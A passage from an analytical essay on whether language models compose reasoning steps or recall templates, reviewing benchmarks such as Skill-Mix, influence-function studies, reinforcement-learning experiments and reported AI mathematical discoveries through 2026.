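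The critics' program doesn't show that the models found the steps for themselves either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so the models had very probably seen the solution many times, and writing it out again would at best be recalling a template. Because the solution is so well known, the puzzle both sides were arguing over is a poor test of whether a model can find a solution itself.

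Later models have overcome many of these failures. By 2025 o3-mini could follow ten-step chains of invented operators almost perfectly, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on lookups of up to ten hops without writing anything down. AI systems have also written research proofs, in which a single bad step can ruin the argument. Compounding errors therefore don't set the fixed limit that Dziri and colleagues feared. Khalid and colleagues warned that their own results might soon be out of date. But higher scores on long chains don't show how a model reaches its answers, since better templates and more careful execution would both raise the score.

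### More combinations than the training text could hold

Even if nobody can search a model's training text, researchers may be able to show that the text was too small to contain examples of everything the model can do. Arora and Goyal (2023) made this argument in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* about skills such as using a metaphor or working out whom "they" refers to.

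Suppose there are 10,000 skills, which make about 416 trillion sets of four. A passage that uses ten skills covers 210 of these sets. If the training text had 100 billion such passages, and no two covered the same set, they would cover about 21 trillion sets, or 5% of the total. A model that could handle 10% of the sets would have to handle many it had never seen. The text would probably cover well under 5%, since writers use some combinations again and again.

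Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the argument into a test. They randomly picked a few skills from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then asked a model for a short text on that topic that used all the skills. For example, they asked for two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a logical inference called modus ponens. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to answer each request with four skills.

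They then estimated how often a given combination should occur in a large public training text. After they removed the most common skills, the remaining ones appeared on average in at most about 1.44% of sentences, and the topics on average in at most 0.22%. The text had at most 50 billion sentences. For five skills and a topic, this gives:

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

A combination would therefore appear 0.07 times on average, so at most about 7% of the combinations could have appeared in the text. GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12% of the combinations. Even if it had copied every combination the text contained, at least 5 of every 12 successes would have been new. For six skills, the text could have contained about 0.1% of the combinations, and GPT-4 earned full marks on about 8%.

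The result for six skills is more convincing than the result for five. The researchers tested 100 combinations of each size, but by my calculation removing the common skills would leave only about 40 combinations of five skills and 30 of six. GPT-4's 12% success rate with five skills would then be about five successes, which is not reliably more than the three or so that copying could explain. Its 8% with six skills would be two or three successes, but copying could hardly explain even one. Both calculations assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. If writers who use one of these skills tend to use several, the text would contain more combinations than estimated.

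The grading was also fairly generous. GPT-4 graded its own work, the researchers spot-checked the grading, and each score used the best of three attempts.

A model that passes has done more than repeat its training text, because it has combined skills in a way it had not read. But the skills may not work together. When asked for a text about duelling that used four skills, GPT-4 wrote a boast about certain victory with roughly one skill per sentence. A template such as "write a sentence for each skill and keep to the topic" would produce much of that. The request also named the skills, so GPT-4 did not have to decide what to combine.

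### Which documents shaped the answer

One can also work backwards from an answer to the training text behind it. The direct way would be to remove a document, train the whole model again and see whether the answer changes, but this would cost far too much for millions of documents. Researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of document x ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

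Here f is the log-probability of the model's answer, and L(x) measures how badly the model predicts document x. The gradients ∇f and ∇L(x) describe how f and L(x) respond to small changes in the model's parameters. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much those changes would worsen the model's predictions of the rest of the training text. A document scores highly if learning to predict it also makes the answer more probable.

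Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training documents for influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it almost never appeared there, even when it was elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope problem tended to influence others, and many of the most influential ones explained how to calculate a slope or contained code that did so.

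These results are evidence against a recalled answer and good evidence for a recalled template. The models had learned a method from documents that used other numbers, and they applied it to the numbers in the question. People also solve most equations by applying a learned method, so using a template doesn't show that a machine reasons less than a person does. However, the problems were easy, and the researchers chose kinds that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training text. The researchers' method can't show whether a model could solve a problem for which no document gave the procedure.

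### Looking for the bridge inside the model

Influence functions concern where an ability came from, but to see whether a model used the bridge on a particular question, researchers have to look inside the model. Yang and colleagues took the internal state that Mistral 7B, a small open model, had formed by the end of a phrase like "the year Scarlett Johansson was born". They copied it into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model wrote "1984". The model wrote the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, which matches the models' much better scores on questions whose bridge is a country.

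This shows that the bridge was often present, but a model can represent something without using it. Changing the bridge gives better evidence that the model uses it. When Shi transplanted the internal state for "Japan", a model's answers improved, so the bridge must have affected them.

General measures of internal activity are less informative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, note that a score can't show whether a right answer came from memory or reasoning. They compared internal activity on 24 sets of test questions, some mainly about facts and others mainly about reasoning, using measures such as how widely a model spreads its attention over the prompt. They describe the differences but make no claim about what causes them. An unusual pattern of activity on logic problems could come from reasoning or only from how the problems are worded.

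### What the tests leave open

Together these tests make a recalled answer very unlikely in some cases. No model can have memorised every chain of invented operators, and the anthem and the university never appeared together in OLMo's training data. Shortcuts are harder to exclude, because a tester has to think of each one before looking for it.

The tests are much worse at distinguishing a recalled template from a new composition. In nearly all of them, the tester gives the model the steps by naming the facts to look up, the operators to apply or the skills to combine. A deflationist can therefore accept every positive result and still say that the models only followed directions. To test whether a model can find the steps itself, researchers need problems whose solution steps appear in neither the question nor the training text, such as discoveries made after the training text ends.

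| Test | A result in favour of composition still allows | A result against composition still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the model knows each link | A recalled answer, a shortcut, a template or a fresh composition | An inability to join the links, too little room to reason, or a formatting error |
| Remove shortcuts | An association that the filters missed, a template or a fresh composition | An inability to join the links silently, though perhaps not in writing |
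| Change names or facts | A cue that survived the change, a template or a fresh composition | Reliance on familiar words or rules, or a reply that was cut short |
| Lengthen or branch the chain | A rule that skips most of the work, a template or a fresh composition | Matching of familiar patterns, or a known method carried out carelessly |
| Count the possible combinations | A template that handles one skill at a time, or a fresh composition | Weakness in a single skill, or a strict grader |
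| Trace influential documents | A template or a fresh composition | A recalled answer, or a document that mattered for some other reason |
| Find the bridge and change it | A template or a fresh composition | A shortcut, or a bridge stored where the researchers did not look |

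## Can training teach a model combinations it was never shown?

Researchers can control a model's training, rather than test a finished model, to find out whether it can combine skills in ways it was never shown. They teach it individual skills, reward it for combining a few of them, and then test it on other combinations.

Most of these experiments concern reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a right answer whatever steps led to it. Some researchers think that RL gives models new skills. Others think that it only amplifies old ones, because the model could already produce the rewarded solutions occasionally and training makes them more frequent. The second view fits the deflationist position, since it implies that the model could already reason this way before RL.

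### Counting attempts

Much of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 92% for 256.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves each in 5% of attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 80% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 5% to 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, where one success is enough, the trained model scores 50%, but the untrained one scores almost 100%.

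*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. With a single attempt, models trained with RL did better than their versions from before RL (the "base models"), but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematical benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

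A model can also reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Among the school-level problems that each model rarely solved, the base model found a sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25, and the RL model for 23 of 25. They concluded that RL had not taken the models beyond what their base models could already do. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend what it could do.

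The finding is good evidence that RL often amplifies what a model can already do. But pass@k gives a model credit for searching through many attempts, and someone with an answer key has to pick out the correct one. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would pass any test if k were large enough, though they found correct solutions at realistic numbers of attempts. Still, a model that needs two attempts avoids most of the search that a model needing a hundred must do. If intelligence shows in how much search a system avoids, as Newell and Simon held, then making a rare chain common is a real gain.

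### The arithmetic of amplification

Most of these studies use an RL method called GRPO. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Training often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, worked out the ideal result of such training. Let Q be the chance that the base model answers a problem correctly. Training in effect multiplies the weight of every correct answer by some factor a, which is larger when the penalty is weaker:

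new chance = aQ ÷ (1 − Q + aQ)

If a is 100, a chance of 1% becomes about 50%, a chance of 0.01% becomes about 1%, and a chance of zero stays at zero.

The formula treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on one can improve its answers to another. A real network also never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. The theorem therefore can't settle whether RL teaches new combinations.

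Ni and colleagues also trained a tiny model, with 45 million parameters, on two operations on short strings. One replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. The model saw each operation applied twice in a row, but never one followed by the other. It scored 0% on the mixed sequence, and stayed at 0% even after RL on that task. When mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the original training data, the model reached 75%.

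GRPO learns from the differences between attempts. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is nothing to make more likely.

### Twenty-five invented functions

The best-known evidence that training can teach new skills comes from a four-stage experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

1. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes immediate repeats, so "aab" becomes "ab", and func_15 puts marks around each character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»".
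2. They taught all 25 functions singly to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model solved problems with the definitions in the prompt, and the researchers then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed, so that it had to remember what each name meant.
3. They split the functions into two groups and applied RL to problems that nested two functions from the first group, such as func_15(func_16("aab")). The reward depended only on whether the final string was right.
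4. They tested the model on nested functions from the second group, including deeper nestings than any it had practised.

For comparison, the researchers trained one copy of the model with RL on single functions only. They gave another copy imitation training, which taught it to reproduce the model's correct solutions to the two-function problems.

| Training after the single functions | Two functions | Three functions |
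|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27% |

With RL that included pairs, accuracy on four functions rose from 1% to 15%. More attempts did not help the untrained model catch up on hard problems. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. The lead shrank on one or two functions, as it had for Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the earlier study mostly used problems the base models could already solve, so the models had little need to learn anything new during RL. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test this explanation on those problems.

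RL on pairs also changed the kinds of errors. Before it, most failures on three functions came from ignoring the nesting altogether. Afterwards none did, and most of the remaining failures were errors within a single function. This change may mean that RL restored an old ability instead of creating a new one. Llama's training data presumably included many nested functions in computer code, and the training on single functions may have led it to handle only one at a time.

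The last experiment is harder to explain that way. In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Without any RL on Countdown, it solved 20% after RL on single string functions and 35% after RL that included nested ones. A model that had practised nesting but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

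A string problem names the functions and their order, whereas a Countdown player has to choose what to combine. There are only 108 ways to combine three numbers two at a time, but 3,888 ways to combine four. With four numbers, the trained model's score fell to about 6%, though the others scored near zero.

### Skills that stayed apart

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in mathematics. They based three kinds of test on Boden's kinds of creativity and used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

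For the test of composition, the model practised two skills separately. In one case it found common factors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

- x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)
- x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1. The model improved a lot on the separate skills, but for almost every pair of skills, it gained little on problems that required both.

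The model did even worse when the method it had practised no longer worked. In training, it went through the cases to count the words that can be spelled with a few given letters. The test asked for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. Going through the cases doesn't work for a general n, but there is a short solution. Three letters make 3ⁿ words of length n, and only the three words that repeat a single letter need too many copies, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3. On most types of problem like this, accuracy was near zero before and after RL. On one type, the model had done unusually well before RL, and RL made it worse.

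Subtracting the unwanted cases is a standard trick, so the model may well have learned it already. Practising another method may have hurt the model's reasoning, just as the story about the tunnel led Gick and Holyoak's students to suggest operations that the problem ruled out.

Yuan and colleagues point out that OMEGA's training never rewarded a composition, and their own model also failed when they rewarded only single functions. But Sun and colleagues also chose problems for OMEGA that a person can't solve by applying one skill and then the other, which makes them harder than a plain chain. Either difference could explain the result.

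Rewarding compositions is not always enough. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, gave a small model arithmetic problems with scrambled names for the numbers, then used RL to train it on chains of three to five such problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but not at all if it had practised only the separate problems. The researchers say this is "in tension with" Yuan's result.

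Another of their experiments tested how models choose between methods. A person can solve these problems by applying the operations in order or by undoing them from the end, and each method suits one of two types of problem. Models that had learned only one method reached 51% and 58% on longer problems after RL. A model that had learned both, but chose between them at random, went from 47% to 96%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe this as selection among strategies that the model already had. That description is accurate, but nobody had labelled the problems with the right method, and choosing well counts as reasoning under R4.

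### A missing pattern

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the form of models' solutions to Countdown puzzles. They removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The base model could write such expressions, but hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. After RL on other puzzles, it learned to use the missing pattern, first with three numbers and then with four.

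Some patterns were harder than others. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), where the part in brackets equals one third. Someone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before working out the divisor.

The smallest model's solutions were right 61% of the time when most of the work came after the division sign, 77% when most came before it, and 88% when the work was split evenly between the two sides. All these solutions use three operations, so counting steps would not have revealed the differences in accuracy. Imitation training produced a different order of difficulty, so the order does not come from the puzzles alone.

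### Two exam problems in one

In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) combined two ordinary mathematics problems into one by making the second depend on the answer to the first. In one example, the first problem defines X as the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, so X is 7. The second problem originally contained the number 1, which the researchers replaced with Y, adding that Y is 6 less than X.

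They trained models on pairs and tested them on chains of three problems.

| Model size (parameters) | RL on ordinary problems | RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These models could already solve many three-problem chains, so the gains could reflect amplification of an existing skill or the learning of a new one. The controls are more informative. On six standard benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 28.1% after RL on ordinary problems and 30.3% after RL on the same number of chained pairs. The average was only 24.8% when the two problems were just printed one after the other, and 28.0% when the intermediate value was given away. The benefit therefore seems to come from having to find the first answer and use it.

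### When a chain becomes a link

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a puzzle that let them check every step a model takes, which isn't possible in most experiments. The puzzle has fixed rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, a solver can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". They trained a model from scratch on single replacements, then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to one letter.

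They also limited the length of each solution, so that the ordinary steps did not fit on harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to write "bae → a" as a single step, a kind of step that had not appeared in its original training. It also learned to make independent replacements at once.

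The length limit makes the contrast look larger than it is, since the base model already knew every rule and failed partly because it lacked the room to apply them. But it also failed on six of the 16 problems where the ordinary solution did fit, so the limit doesn't explain all of its failures.

Imitation training also produced shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and nine failures. Imitation trains the model to copy the whole successful attempt, including the invalid shortcut. RL compares successes with failures, and makes the shortcut less likely because it is much more common among the failures.

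Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, simplified logical circuits. Its shortcuts carried over to a type of simplification that training had never required.

A lemma in mathematics contains nothing beyond the steps it replaces, so a deflationist who makes that objection to "bae → a", which replaces two steps, could make it to lemmas too.

### Why single skills do not add up

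*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compares reinforcement learning (RL) on single steps with RL on whole tasks. In one task, the model starts with the list [1, 2, 3], inserts 4 at position 2, deletes the item at position 0 and inserts 5 at position 1. Positions are counted from zero, so the result is [2, 5, 4, 3].

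Training on whole tasks also improved, or at least preserved, performance on single steps, but training on single steps did little for whole tasks. The gap was wider when the model had to alternate between inserting and deleting, and widest when it had to work along separate branches and then combine the results. On those branching problems, the accuracy of the model trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero, although it performed the individual steps almost perfectly. Training on whole tasks helped a lot, but accuracy still dropped sharply as the problems grew. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also reports that training on compound solutions can generalise better than training on isolated parts.

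This is partly because errors accumulate, as they do in any long chain. The middle of a task also presents situations that are rare in single-step practice, so the model may make more errors per step there. The reverse transfer is easier because the first step of every whole task is a single-step problem.

The asymmetry also appeared in a small test that required the model to call software tools. But the gains were modest when the whole tasks required skills the model had never practised.

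### What separates success from failure

A model needs to perform each skill reliably on its own, as the complete failure on Countdown without the basics shows. It also has to perform each skill on whatever the previous step produces. For instance, Func_15 makes a string three times as long, which makes the next function harder to apply than it was in practice.

Training also has to reward composition, and the model has to succeed sometimes to receive that reward. With eight attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is 0.08%. Yuan's model could already solve some two-function problems before RL, while Ni's could not solve any mixed sequences. Krishnamurthy started RL on chains of at least three parts, so a low initial success rate may also explain part of the disagreement with Yuan. A blind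 guess is right one time in eleven on Krishnamurthy's problems, so some of the rewards may have gone to guesses that involved no composition.

Models also do worse as the test moves further from their training. Models trained on pairs of functions handled three functions fairly often and four less often. They did far worse when they had to merge two skills or abandon a familiar method. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so their failures don't show what the much larger models of late 2026 can't do.

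### Is a reward an instruction?

A reward for a right answer carries at most one bit, "right" or "wrong", so it does not specify how to combine skills. Rewarding a whole set of compositions does give the model a hint that joining skills helps in problems like these. That is close to telling Gick and Holyoak's students that one of the stories might help. Few people would say that a teacher who marks a pupil's exercises with only ticks and crosses has told the pupil how to solve the next, different exercise.

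The researchers helped the models with more than rewards, though. They chose problems in which joining skills was the way to succeed, and often wrote the steps into the question. The string problems name the functions, and the list problems give the operations in order, so R3 fails there whether or not a reward counts as an instruction. Those models learned to follow directions that they had previously followed badly.

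The case for R3 is stronger in Countdown. Neither the puzzle nor the training examples gave Park's model the missing pattern, and the model had to recognise which puzzles needed it. A deflationist can reply that the base model could already write A/B + C, so training taught it only when to do so. But knowing when to use a familiar step is a large part of finding a route to the answer.

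## Are AI discoveries new ideas or new combinations of old ones?

Real discoveries are a better test of R3, the premise that nobody told the reasoner which links to use, than Countdown puzzles are. Nobody could have included the solution steps in an open problem in mathematics or biology, because nobody knows the answer, while the researcher who sets a Countdown puzzle does. The test doesn't work if somebody solved the problem long ago and the solution was forgotten, which has happened several times.

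### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had only found published papers containing the solutions. On his site, "open" means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the announcement.

GPT-5 found proofs that were already complete, so it didn't choose their steps or connect them. Finding them was still useful, because an old solution may appear in a paper on another subject and in different terms, where a keyword search will miss it.

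The next mistake was harder to classify. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. This time the model had written out a proof instead of citing one. It may have worked out the proof itself, which would make the proof P-creative in Boden's sense, or it may have recalled something it had read.

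In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. With the help of Gemini, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of the 13 problems it settled had already been solved. By then Barreto and Price had solved problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

### A hypothesis about bacteria

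Google's AI co-scientist uses several copies of Gemini to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Google presented it in February 2025 with an example from the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. He had spent years studying pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria inside virus-like particles. These pieces make their own protein shells but not the tails that a particle needs to attach to a bacterium. Penadés wanted to know how the same pieces got into so many species.

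Penadés's team had found that cf-PICIs, a type of mobile DNA, spread between bacterial species by taking tails from many different viruses, each suited to different bacteria. The team had not yet published this when Google's AI co-scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

It did not, but it did have his team's 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The answer is only a short step from there, because tails from more kinds of virus would let them enter more kinds of bacteria. Penadés later said that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

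The scientists therefore chose the question and supplied the most important link. The system still had to rank this explanation above others, and experiments had already confirmed it. But its task was much easier than that of Swanson, who had to find both of the literatures he connected. The team had also spent most of its ten years establishing by experiment that the answer was true, so the headlines about a machine solving the same problem in two days compared two different jobs.

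### A formula from the first course in number theory

A set of whole numbers is primitive if none of them divides another, as with 2, 5, 9 and 21. In problem 1196, each number n in such a set gets the weight 1/(n log n), and the question is how large the sum of the weights can be when every n is large. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that it can barely exceed 1. The best earlier bound, by Jared Duker Lichtman, was about 1.4.

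In April 2026 Price obtained a proof of the conjecture from an OpenAI model. The proof relied on a formula that number theorists learn early, which expresses the logarithm of a number as a sum over the prime powers that divide it. For example, the prime powers that divide 12 are 2, 4 and 3. Each contributes the logarithm of its prime, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

This formula can turn division into a game of chance. Starting from 12, the player divides by 2 with probability log 2/log 12 (about 28%), by 4 with the same probability, and by 3 with probability log 3/log 12 (about 44%). The formula guarantees that the probabilities add up to 1. Every number the player reaches divides all the earlier ones, so a game can land in a primitive set at most once, which limits how much weight the set can have.

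Nobody working on primitive sets had used the formula this way. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said people who had tried the problem all began with the same standard moves. Lichtman compared the proof to a good chess opening that players had overlooked out of habit.

Price can't have supplied the route, because by his own account he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. Quanta Magazine reports that he and Barreto had found GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. That hints that a solution exists, but not which formula to use.

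### Points one unit apart

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. A finer grid gives more pairs if its spacing makes the unit distance occur in many directions. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², so a grid point well away from the edge has 16 others at a distance of √65 grid steps. Shrinking the grid until that distance equals one unit gives about 8n pairs.

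In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do much better than a well-chosen grid, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture using tools from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. The tools were old, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, "without any hesitation". Jacob Tsimerman called it "an intimidating construction". Both comments appeared in a companion paper that OpenAI released with the result, and Tsimerman announced in July that he was joining the company. Other mathematicians' use of the result is more independent evidence of its value. People improved on it within weeks, and four mathematicians,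 including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture about sums and products.

### A new idea about the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another. Its zeros, the inputs for which it returns zero, contain detailed information about the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros have a real part of ½ and so lie on one vertical line, called the critical line.

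Until August 2026, mathematicians could prove that about 41.7% of the Riemann zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. According to 凤凰网's *突发！Claude黎曼猜想最大突破，已被人类数学家验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, they had raised the figure by only 0.8 percentage points in 37 years. *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* (Claude, 2026) raised it to two-thirds, and to 67.25% with some refinement. Anthropic lists an unreleased Claude model as the paper's author.

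The proof starts from an argument that Hugh Montgomery published in 1973. A zero can be repeated, just as x² = 0 has the solution 0 twice, and the number of repetitions is its multiplicity. Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis and showed that for 100 zeros, counted with repetitions, the squares of the multiplicities add up to at most about 133. For a repeated zero, the square is at least twice the multiplicity. For an unrepeated zero, the square is 1, which is one less than twice the multiplicity. The squares therefore add up to at least 200 minus the number of unrepeated zeros, so at least about 67 of the zeros, or two-thirds, must be unrepeated.

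Montgomery needed the Riemann hypothesis because zeros off the line can add negative terms, which spoil the comparison. In 2024 four mathematicians showed that the part of the calculation involving primes holds without the hypothesis. Two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, then identified the remaining obstacle and asked in print what would follow if someone could remove it.

Claude's proof avoids the obstacle by arranging the same information in a matrix, a square table of numbers. Each zero on the line contributes one positive direction to the matrix, and each pair of zeros off the line contributes one positive and one negative. A nineteenth-century theorem by James Joseph Sylvester then limits how many positive directions the pairs can add. An inequality for matrices, which follows from an older one by John von Neumann, replaces Montgomery's step of squaring the multiplicities.

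Nearly all of this already existed. Enrico Bombieri had even used the negative directions to count zeros off the line. The paper calls its new ingredient "a linear-algebraic reading" of the earlier sum. A shorter version says that Claude knew of no previous proof that combined these counts with Montgomery's calculation.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, it first tried 650 ideas without success. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". One copy was assigned to find a limit on the number of negative directions. The limit it found was useless, but it noticed that counting the positive directions instead would show that at least half of the zeros lie on the line. Sumner asked whether the figure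 could go higher, and another copy found the inequality that raised it to two-thirds.

So the people involved supplied an ambitious goal and the instruction to continue, but not the route. The closest thing to a hint is the printed question by Goldston and Suriajaya. A patent examiner could cite it as a reason to look for a way around the obstacle, but it doesn't identify what to combine. The search was also far from blind, since 650 bad ideas, though a lot for a person to try, are very few compared with the trillions of possible routes in even a short chain.

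In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, said the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". He also said he saw no way to extend the approach to the Riemann hypothesis itself. A few weeks later, the mathematician Youness Lamzouri confirmed the result and published a shorter proof of a stronger result.

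Maynard's comment is consistent with the long list of borrowed ingredients. Matrices, positive directions and Montgomery's sum were all familiar. The idea was that counting directions could replace an assumption that had limited the method for half a century.

### What AI had not yet done by August

Later that month, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argued that such results have a common limit. It divides AI's mathematical successes into two kinds. Some are counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture. That counterexample was easy to check but hard to find among a vast number of possibilities. The others apply known techniques that experts on the problem either didn't know or didn't think to use.

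The essay places the unit distance result in the second group, although it is also a counterexample. The essay suggests that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But such an expert had no particular reason to work on this problem, and most people who did work on it were trying to prove the conjecture. A language model has some knowledge of every field, so it doesn't depend on the right specialist taking an interest.

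The essay accepts that AI can be creative, and it counts choosing the right direction and noticing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, which is the same point as R4. But it claims that there is another form, which AI had not shown. Mathematicians often make progress by working out which objects are central to a question and then building a theory around them. No AI had yet developed "a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. The essay concludes that current systems are very good at searching and recombining, weak at building deep and sustained theory, and still mostly incapable of "true novelty". It predicts that this limit will disappear, probably sooner rather than later.

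This is a more careful version of the deflationary argument than D1–D4. In this version, a new route can be creative, but new concepts are something more. Its weakest step is the suggestion about what an expert would have found, because nobody can now test this and hindsight makes routes look easier than they were. The essay also calls the results "relatively low-hanging fruit", which was a reasonable description of some problems on Bloom's list, but only for a short time.

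### The October proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 377 results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be. The full Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the critical line. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

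Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof instead relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn is well placed to judge because the proof relies partly on techniques he and Radziwiłł pioneered.

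The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros that Bryce Kerr and Ben Green shortened came from the same batch. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Barreto got it down to three pages in an attempt to use "more elementary classical machinery". Green obtained his version by talking to OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kerr, who says he starts by asking an AI to explain "the new ideas", evidently thinks a proof can have new ideas and still use classical machinery.

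These proofs fit the essay's description of what AI could do, but they also show that its distinction is a poor guide to how much recombination can achieve. If combining known ideas can settle a question that experts thought would take new concepts, then the experts had underestimated what the known ideas could do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a large family of related functions. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

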